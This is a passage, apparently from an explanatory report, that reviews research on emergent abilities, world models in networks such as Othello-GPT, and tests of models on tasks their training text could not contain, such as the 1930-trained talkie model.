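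They extend this to models with instruction training, which they think lets a model use in-context learning without being given examples. Their evidence is that a 6.7-billion-parameter model given examples and a 770-million-parameter model with instruction training beat chance on largely the same tasks, with different results on five of 21. This is weak support because two models can pass the same easy tasks by different means.

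The main result of Lu's experiments is sound for the models tested, the largest of which was the original GPT-3. The experiments help locate the source of an ability, but they don't give a reason to discount it, because learning from a prompt is itself an ability that next-token prediction produced. People who ask for a design also nearly always supply a description and often an example. If a model reads the rules of an unfamiliar storage system in the prompt and designs a correct queue for it, it has used in-context learning to produce what the person wanted.

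### Same size, different luck

Nearly all of these graphs show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, varying only the random seed, a number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training examples.

In one task, addition, the networks practised on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits, so they had to learn a procedure that worked beyond the lengths they had practised. At many sizes, some networks generalised well, others failed, and few fell in between. On a second task, counting, the plot of performance against network size showed a sudden jump for one seed and a nearly straight line for another.

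An invented example shows how this creates jumps. Suppose that at one size 30 per cent of networks learn the procedure and get 90 per cent of sums right, while the rest get none. At the next size, 60 per cent learn it. The average score rises from 27 to 54 per cent, without a sudden change. But a researcher who trains one network at each size has a 42 per cent chance of seeing a jump from 0 to 90 per cent. Otherwise, both networks fail to learn the procedure (28 per cent), both learn it (18 per cent), or only the smaller one does (12 per cent).

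Zhao and colleagues found this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful networks rose gradually. Success on the longer sums also required a minimum size. Networks with one layer never managed these sums, however wide they were, and successes appeared abruptly at three layers. With most random seeds, networks of that size still failed, so a single series of models can jump at a size well above the one where the ability becomes possible.

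To check whether the scoring had created the two groups, they then scored the networks with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The networks still fell into two groups, so a smoother score does not always remove the jump.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test they took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights and went on training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. For the smaller model the results depended on the share of MMLU questions:

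- At 5 per cent, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero.
- At 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and another reached 25 per cent or more.
- Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher.

The larger model did at least about that well in every run at 10 per cent. These results are weak evidence about reasoning, because guessing among four options scores 25 per cent. The groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to reply with a valid letter. The addition experiment is better evidence about procedures, though it used much smaller networks.

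A model that fails at a design task isn't necessarily too small for it, because another model of the same size might succeed. Developers rarely train a flagship model twice, so nobody knows how often repeating the training would produce a model that fails where the released one succeeds.

### Learning where to look

Zhao's experiments don't show what the lucky networks learn. To find out, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied attention heads, the components of a transformer's attention layers. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. The pattern of weights is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

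They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and saved copies (checkpoints) from throughout training. There were four tasks:

- copying a string that appeared earlier in the prompt;
- completing a word fragment that had appeared before;
- continuing a numbered list;
- working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

An ability counted as present once the correct token was the model's most probable one. At the smaller sizes, some training runs never learned to copy the string, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The scoring rule can't explain this jump, because probability is continuous.

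Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the same prompt through both checkpoints, but in the earlier one they replaced one head's attention weights with those from the later checkpoint and left the rest of the network unchanged. They repeated this for every head, picked the 16 that raised the correct token's probability most, and replaced the weights of all 16 together. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the missing performance.

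For example, to copy the next number in "4 7 9 2 4 7", a network has to find the earlier 7 and identify the number after it. Some heads had learned to attend to the preceding token, which lets the network tag the 9 as "comes after 7". Another had learned to find that tag and copy the 9. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention weights almost evenly. The earlier checkpoint could already use the right information when it had it, but its heads didn't attend to the tokens that provided it.

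This is the best causal evidence so far about what changes in a jump. However, the inserted patterns came from a network that had already learned the task, so the earlier checkpoint's ability was not latent in this report's sense. Choosing the 16 most helpful heads on one prompt also risks picking heads that help only on that prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the heads chosen for different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict, which reduces this risk.

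A second set of experiments suggests why such patterns appear abruptly. The researchers gave small transformers a row of 16 random bits and trained them to predict whether three particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. A network that attends to only two of those bits does no better than one that attends to none, because the third can still make the total odd or even. The network therefore gets little guidance from training until it attends to all three. When the researchers pushed attention towards the right bits, the networks learned almost immediately.

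The search also gets harder as the number of possible patterns grows. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, and networks given patterns like that made no progress in 10,000 training steps.

All of this concerns elementary tasks and models with under a billion parameters. If it carries over to design, we might expect long specifications to be hard because some faults can be seen only by connecting several details that may be pages apart. To see the fault in the cancelled purchase, for example, someone has to connect the retry rule, the list of failed jobs and the cancellation, not just two of them.

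### Capability and intelligence

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence does not require a sudden jump, so they consider the debate about jumps mostly irrelevant. A fluid has emergent properties because a few quantities, such as pressure, predict its behaviour without the need to track individual molecules, and it would have those properties even if they had appeared gradually. To show emergence in a language model, they would want evidence that the network has formed compressed internal descriptions and uses them.

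They also distinguish emergent capability, which means performing tasks well, from emergent intelligence, which means using a few general ideas to solve many problems, often by analogy and with little modification. They call this doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists applied to gravity and then to electricity and sound. A vast collection of calculators could outperform any mathematician at arithmetic, but it would still be doing "more with more". They think language models have at best shown emergent capability.

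By this standard, a model could design a thousand good message queues using a thousand specialised routines and still not be intelligent. An intelligent designer would see that a message queue, a clinic's paper forms and a bank transfer share one problem, which is that a sender who gets no reply can't tell whether the message or the reply was lost.

Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that this standard excludes most human thinking. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak, people read about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to send several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story came as part of a memory task, only three of 15 people found the solution. When the experimenters told people to use the story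 as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent gave full or partial solutions in another.

Human experts can be just as narrow. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large store of specialised responses. He argues that if we call that intelligence in people, we should be prepared to call an "archipelago of experts" in a machine intelligent too.

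Kilov is right that failing to transfer an idea unprompted doesn't set models apart from people. But he accepts that scientists sometimes unify distant fields, so the distinction still describes a real difference between two ways of solving problems. That difference matters to someone who needs a queue for conditions nobody has met before, because a store of specialised responses may not include one that fits. In the tumour experiment, most people failed without a one-sentence hint and most succeeded with it, so testing a model without any hint may measure whether it notices an analogy rather than whether it can use one.

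### Why a jump doesn't show generality

Even a real jump in performance does not show what the model has learned. Suppose a model is memorising a 300-token description of the standard job queue, and the test requires the exact text. At 99 per cent accuracy per token, the model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 74 per cent of the time. On a graph, this would look like a sudden gain in design ability, even though the model had only become better at reciting the text.

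In Lu's results, one of the two clear surprises was the largest model's success on questions about Hindu mythology, which tested pure recall. On four other tasks, including one about implied meaning, the researchers judged that memory could answer none of the 50 questions they inspected. The largest model beat chance on all four, and smaller models in the same family had already shown the trend. Recall can also improve gradually, as trivia scores did in Du's experiments, and networks can learn a general procedure suddenly, as many of Zhao's did with addition.

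A model that was learning to check any queue by working through the possible crashes might find three of ten planted faults at one model size, five at the next and seven at the third. Its scores would rise without a jump, yet it would be a much better designer than the model that had suddenly learned to recite. If the workers were moved behind a one-way link, for example, the reciting model's design would still require acknowledgements that they could not send.

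## Whether models recover the rules of the system that produced their data

A model that repeats the standard design for a job queue can score as well on familiar questions as one that has learned how queues behave. To tell the two apart, researchers train networks on records of systems whose rules they fully know, such as a board game or a street map. They can then check whether a network has learned the rules or only what the records usually look like.

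Suppose a network has learned to predict the log of a queue with room for 50 jobs. Correct predictions of rejections are the weakest evidence that it counts the waiting jobs, because something other than counting might produce them. Researchers get stronger evidence by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the number of waiting jobs from the network's activity (the numbers it computes at each layer). A successful probe shows that the activity contains the count, but the network may never use it. For the strongest evidence, researchers edit the activity until the probe reads 50 instead of 30, and leave the log unchanged. If the network now predicts a rejection, it was using the count.

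Correct predictions can be weak evidence that a model has recovered the rules of a system. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

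### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token naming a square, such as C5 or D6, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games,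 had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 25 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. But linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, always got more than 20 per cent wrong.

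Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why linear probes had trouble recovering the colours of discs. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour, so a disc that stays black changes label every turn. Recovering the colour requires combining the label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum. When Nanda and colleagues used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, linear probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time.

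To make each edit, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its computation. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 mistakes without an edit and 0.12 with one, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. On boards that no legal game can produce, the edits cut the average from 2.6 to 0.06. Similarity to the training games can't easily explain that result, since none of them contained such a position. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding a vector to the activity at each layer.

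The network sometimes predicts legal moves without using the full board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both methods.

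Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, whereas independent errors on each move would give at most 0.2 per cent. Earlier training on language mostly didn't help. After 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 49 per cent of the time when trained from scratch and 74 per cent when it had already been trained on English.

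### What a probe's score means without a floor

A probe that reads 90 per cent of the squares correctly sounds impressive, but some of that accuracy may be available to anyone who glances at the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict. The useful number is the share of the range between them that the probe recovers:

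$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

For Othello, Garg's floor is the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. This requires only remembering which squares each player has used, and when. Classifiers that had this information and no access to the network got 80 per cent of squares right. They can always identify empty squares, since nobody has played there, and they got about 65 per cent of the occupied ones right. The ceiling is 100 per cent because the moves determine the board. Garg then trained new probes on Othello-GPT:

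| Labels and probe | Probe | Floor | Share of the range recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty; linear | 74% | 80% | None (below the floor) |
| Black, white or empty; nonlinear | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs or empty; linear | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The re-analysis mostly supports the original claim. The range above this floor comes entirely from the effects of flips, so a probe that recovers 92 per cent of it captures nearly everything that has to be worked out. The 45 per cent figure is probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did. The 98.3 per cent accuracy that Li and colleagues published would correspond to about 91 per cent of the range above the same floor, although the test positions differ. A floor that included guesses about some of the flips would be higher and would reduce all of these shares.

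Other well-known results did worse. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that the language model Llama-2 represents the locations of places. Garg measured this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that a prediction accounts for. For places around the world, predictions from the spelling of the name alone score 0.61 and a probe on the largest model scores 0.91, so the model adds a lot. For places in New York City, spelling scores 0.33, and the probes score 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. The New York scores are not evidence that the models represent a map of the city, because place names often include a borough or a street number.

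### When a list of local rules is a world model

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the network gets from its representation of the board to a legal move. They examined single neurons, units that each output one number. For every neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds the opponent's piece and the one after that holds the current player's piece, which makes the empty square a legal move.

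Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. Excluding the middle of the board, the move lost at least 99 per cent of its probability in 7.7 per cent of the matching cases and 0.8 per cent of the others. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but in more than nine out of ten matching cases the move kept over 1 per cent of its original probability by other means.

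The contrast researchers often draw between a "bag of heuristics" like this one and a world model is misleading for legal moves in Othello, because the official rule is equivalent to a list of local patterns. If five squares lie beyond an empty one in some direction, a move to the empty square can trap one, two, three or four discs along that line, which makes four patterns. The total for every direction from all 60 playable squares is 960. A network that had all 960 and applied them to an accurate internal board would identify the legal moves correctly in every position, including positions that could never arise in a game. It would have a world model, if that means a representation of a system's state and rules that the network uses for its predictions.

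A bag of heuristics falls short where no rule applies or where a rule is only usually right. Singh and colleagues cite a neuron in an early layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as a player's if that player has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often correct, but the player may have used A4 to trap discs on a diagonal, in which case the row doesn't change. Many such rules combined can predict ordinary games well, but they can all fail at once in an unusual game.

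No list of local patterns covers all of arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics rather than a single procedure. For example, one neuron raises the probability of answers such as 5, 05 and 005, and they classified it as responding both to results between 4 and 6 and to a pattern of digits. Such rules could combine to give a correct answer. Suppose one neuron raises the probability of answers between 80 and 90, and another raises the probability of answers that end in 3. Together they give 83 for 47 + 36, although neither performs addition. This method works only for ranges that the model learned rules for in training, whereas carrying digits works for numbers of any length.

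### Programs that meet a specification

Othello-GPT follows a game, but it never has to produce something that meets a requirement. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studies a task closer to design. It uses Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. This version of Karel had five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example began with a specification, which showed five grids before and after the program ran. The program itself followed, in six to ten instructions. The text never showed the grids partway through a run.

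After training on 500,000 examples, a 350-million-parameter model wrote working programs for 92.4 per cent of new specifications. It was an ordinary transformer and lacked a built-in ability to recognise tests, which Bender and Koller had thought necessary.

While the model wrote each program, probes used its internal activity to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction. The best probe averaged 82 per cent across the three. But this probe was a small neural network, so it might have learned to carry out the instructions itself if the model's activity contained only the starting grids and the instructions so far.

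Jin and Rinard tested whether the model's activity only recorded the instructions by changing what the instructions meant. In the most extreme version, "turn right" meant "move", "move" meant "turn left", and the other three instructions also got new meanings. They traced the same programs under the false meanings and trained new probes to read those traces from the same activity. If the activity only recorded the instructions, a probe should learn the false meanings as easily as the real ones.

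| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did better with the real meanings every time, so the model's activity contains some information about what the instructions do. But the margins are small. With the last column as a baseline, the two-layer probe recovers about a quarter of the remaining range and the one-layer probe about 37 per cent, far less than the 92 per cent for Othello. This comparison is rough because the false meanings send the robot along different paths, which may be harder to predict.

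The test also changed only what the probe had to read, and didn't edit the model's activity to see whether it would write a different program. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls it an open question whether the model uses its internal simulation to solve the puzzles.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points, and another from random walks. Both almost always chose a legal next turn. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips, and probes could read the current intersection from either model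 more than 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the models' maps were coherent. Their compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two different situations, lists the continuations possible in one but not the other, and measures how many of these the model allows only where they are possible.

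| Model | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi directions, shortest routes | 10% | 20% |
| Taxi directions, random walks | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% |

The model fails the compression test on a pair of routes if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route but not the other. If mismatches were independent and affected only 2.3 per cent of continuations, the model would still fail half the time, so a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half the map is wrong.

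But random mistakes alone didn't explain the errors. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it had streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above other streets. A map they drew from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

To test whether the models could recover from detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when they replaced half of its turns. A model with a somewhat incoherent map can evidently still recover from detours if its training included many random routes.

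The Othello results follow the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 140,000 championship games, and their probes read its board with about 91 per cent accuracy. If Garg's floor of 80 per cent is about right for these games too, that figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves nearly half of the range between the floor and perfect accuracy unexplained. This network failed the coherence tests badly, and replacing 10 per cent of its moves with other legal ones ruined nearly every game.

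Random moves probably help because they lead into situations that sensible players and drivers avoid. The random sets were also much larger, which might also explain the benefit, but more text alone doesn't seem to be enough. Vafa and colleagues trained a third taxi model on shortest routes with varying traffic, and it did about as badly as the first despite having 14 times as much text.

They also tried a version of these tests on general language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it allowed the same further statements for both in only 21 per cent of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones, but it illustrates that a model can get every final answer right and still handle the steps before them inconsistently.

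### Orbits with and without gravity

A model that predicts perfectly may still have learned nothing it can use for a different task. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model's predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with $R^2$ above 0.9999.

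The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In the correct law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For five sets of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass. When they gave another model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found the correct law.

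That comparison is a little unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the network had almost no way to infer that mass, which the other model was given. Acceleration would have been a better target, because the planet's mass cancels out. But the missing mass can't explain the whole failure, since the network did have the distances, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

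Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves. This is consistent with the edits to Othello-GPT, which showed that the network uses a board for its original task, because predicting legal moves requires only the parts of the board that affect them. A network may learn only as much of a system as its predictions require, as with the queue's log that contained no power cut.

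In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. In Vafa's network, each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones, and the network never fully learned which were close together. In a simpler test, a network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of the bins when their number doubled. Without a good map, a network can't work out distances or a force that depends on them.

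Liu and colleagues tested three changes on simplified orbits:

- They gave the network the coordinates as numbers, so it didn't have to learn which positions were close. This alone made long predictions unstable, because small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the best network with bins at every size of training set.
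- They varied how many past positions the network could use.

The first two changes produced Kepler's solution. When the network could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it could use only the two latest positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they give the planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's method needs.

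The network with the longer history learned the less general solution but made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. This is some evidence against the view that reducing the loss pushes a network towards the underlying laws, at least when all the data come from one kind of situation and fitting a curve is enough to predict them.

The result is also less of a discovery than it may appear, because Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's laws need only two positions and chose the limit for that reason. They relied on linear probes and didn't edit the network's activity, so the network may represent the force without using it. Every simulated sun also had the same pull, so the force depends only on the planet's position, and some of the 0.9 could come from a simple relation to position.

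### From closed systems to design

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only on sequences can form a model of the world and use it to produce its output. It learned to represent a board it never saw, and editing that representation changed the moves it predicted. Jin and Rinard's results show that a network can also learn to meet specifications from examples alone. The fact that language models only predict tokens is therefore not enough to show that they can't design systems.

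Varied data probably helps with design too. Most manuals describe a job queue in normal operation, with a few standard failures, much as the taxi data contained mainly efficient routes. Incident reports, bug trackers and stress-test logs are more like the random walks, because they record what happens after a worker crashes during a retry or a disk fills up overnight. A model that has learned from many of these should cope better when a requirement rules out the usual design.

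But Othello is much smaller and better documented than anything an engineer has to design. The network had 20 million games, or roughly a billion moves, to learn 64 squares and 960 patterns from. Nobody has written a billion lines about a queue behind a one-way link, so a model has to work out how such a queue behaves from texts about other systems. None of the experiments on single games, maps or orbits tests whether models can do this.

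The researchers also knew that the state of the game is a board, so they could train a probe for each square. The state of a queue that nobody has designed yet depends on the design. It might include the jobs on each disk, the identifiers of finished jobs and the time left before each retry. Deciding what the system must remember is a large part of designing it.

Othello-GPT's task also doesn't involve choosing rules. A network can track every flip and still be unable to design a version of Othello that gives the second player a fair chance. Jin and Rinard's model did have to make choices when writing programs, but the programs were at most a few lines long and had no loops or conditions. Even the simplest reliable queue needs a condition, such as a time limit for retries.

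In one respect, Othello-GPT had a harder task than a large language model that writes out its working, because it had to reconstruct the board inside its eight layers at every move. The large language model can keep a written list of which jobs are on which disk after each crash, and an engineer can check the list.

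## Performance on tasks the training text could not contain

When a model trained on the modern web designs a working queue for a one-way link, testers can almost never tell whether it worked out the design from texts about other systems or read a forum post in which someone had already solved the problem. Testers can get around this by using a model whose training text is older than the task, changing the rules of a familiar task, or inventing a new task and keeping it secret.

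### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie could write Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after 1930. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and tests check the finished function. The prompt also included a few randomly chosen completed functions, from which a model could pick up the notation. The score was pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests.

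The test compared a series of model pairs with the same architecture, one trained on text from before 1931 and the other on the web. The web models did far better, which is unsurprising because the web contains code. The pre-1931 models improved slowly but steadily as training computation rose from about $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ operations. Every program they got right was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt.

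This slow rise may occur because larger models are better at working out what a description requires, or just because they copy lines of unfamiliar symbols more accurately. A model that copies a line accurately and then changes it slightly will sometimes be right by luck, and 100 attempts give it many chances.

### One changed sign

The most interesting success is the decoder for the five-place shift cipher, which talkie wrote by changing a plus to a minus. This is slightly more impressive than it sounds, because talkie had to change the right sign out of three. Python's code for the letter "a" is 97, so the line also subtracts 97 to get a position between 0 and 25, and adds 97 again at the end. Reversing either of those signs would give the wrong letters or crash the program. But a model that reversed one sign at random would pick the right one a third of the time, and under pass@100 it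 has to do so only once in 100 attempts.

Old arithmetic textbooks explain that subtraction undoes addition, and old books on secret writing tell the reader to shift the letters back. If Talkie's answer wasn't luck, the model may have applied this idea to a notation it had seen only in the prompt. That would be real transfer from prose to code, of the kind the combination view predicts, but it would involve only one familiar pair of opposites, which is much less than a general understanding of inverse functions.

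An easy control would be to keep the encoder and ask for a function that applies the shift twice. The correct edit changes the 5 to a 10 and leaves every sign alone, so a model that tends to reverse signs would get it wrong. If talkie passed, the multiplication cipher would be the next test.

### Leaked facts and bad scans

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction, but some later text still gets into the training data. They report that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These facts come from misdated documents and from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. A filter for anachronistic phrases caught some of these documents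 and missed others.

Modern text in the training data probably matters little for the Python test. A modern preface to a Victorian novel may mention the war but rarely contains a program, and a model that had read much code would have done better. Such text matters more for a test that bears directly on design. Levine and colleagues propose checking whether vintage models can arrive at inventions made after their cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. One misdated engineering textbook could contain the answer. Inventors had also been describing helicopters for decades before 1931, so a fair test would have to require what was new in Sikorsky's design.

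The quality of the text is another problem, because every page had to be transcribed from a scan. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Text quality can't be the main reason Talkie programs poorly, though, because it did about as well as its web-trained twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, which it learned from the same text.

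By current standards, talkie is a weak model. In tests for *A Language Model from 1913*, it answered 55.8 per cent of an easy set of school science questions correctly. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of talkie's size, got 50.8 per cent, and a modern Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters got 77.4 per cent. Models of GPT-2's standard fail to design a job queue even after training on the web, so if talkie also fails, that is weak evidence about what prose can teach.

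A larger vintage model would be more informative. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past that appeared in September, still tested the talkie with 13 billion parameters.

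### A hundred thousand software repairs

Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, points out that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem and that talkie can't, "not really". The comparison is a bit unfair, because that person would have months of lessons and a machine to practise on, whereas talkie had a few examples in a prompt.

In May 2026 ricdomolm, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fine-tuned the 1930 base model to make *talkie-1930-coder*. According to the model card, the training data was 100,000 trajectories from SWE-smith, a collection of software-repair tasks. Each trajectory records a coding agent reading a bug report, running commands, looking at the results and editing the program. The developer also made a companion model, *talkie-web-coder*, by applying the same recipe to the web-trained twin.

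Both models then tried to fix 446 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a test that the strongest models have outgrown. They had one attempt at each bug per run, and ricdomolm repeated the whole test several times:

| Pretraining text | Bugs fixed in each run | Average | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% | 0.69 points |
| Modern web | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% | 1.04 points |

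The difference is 1.27 percentage points, and most of it comes from one good web run. The other two web runs only equalled the best 1930 runs. With so few runs, a standard 95 per cent interval for the difference is about −0.8 to 3.4 points, so the bases might be equally good, or the web base might be considerably better. The interval covers chance variation in testing but not in training, because there was only one fine-tuned model of each kind. Zhao and colleagues' results from hundreds of small networks show how much variation in training can matter.

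If the two base models really are nearly equal, there are two possible explanations. Training on prose may have given the 1930 model general skills, such as following an argument, finding the relevant passage and keeping track of several things at once, which fine-tuning only had to adapt to programming. Or fine-tuning may have taught both models nearly everything they used, so that their earlier training hardly mattered. The second explanation is plausible because the fine-tuning set was large. In *mini-coder*, an earlier project built on the same collection, 400,000 trajectories came to about 5.5 billion tokens. At that average length, talkie's 100,000 trajectories would contain about 1.4 billion tokens of software repair.

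The experiment lacks a control network with the same architecture and random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same trajectories. If that network also fixed about 4 per cent of the bugs, pretraining would have contributed almost nothing. It would probably fix almost none, because it would have to learn English from the bug reports as well as learning to program. That result would show that pretraining mattered, but not why. Pretraining on any ordered sequences might make a network better at learning, so a second control could start from a network pretrained on something like Othello games. If the 1930 base clearly outperformed that control, its advantage would come from having been pretrained on prose.

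Varying the amount of practice would also help. A well-prepared base model should need less practice, so it should be far ahead of a poorly prepared one after 1,000 trajectories, even if the two end up level after 100,000.

Some evidence already suggests that the base model matters. According to *ricdomolm/mini-coder-1.7b*, a fine-tuned Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 18.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt, about four times talkie's rate. The comparison is rough because the Qwen model had four times as many trajectories and a slightly different set of bugs. Still, fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain performance. The two talkie base models may have scored about the same because both were poor.

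### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Strong modern models are trained on text from across the web. To test them despite this, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took tasks that models do well and changed one rule in each (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023). They asked the models for sums in base 9, programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and judgements about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

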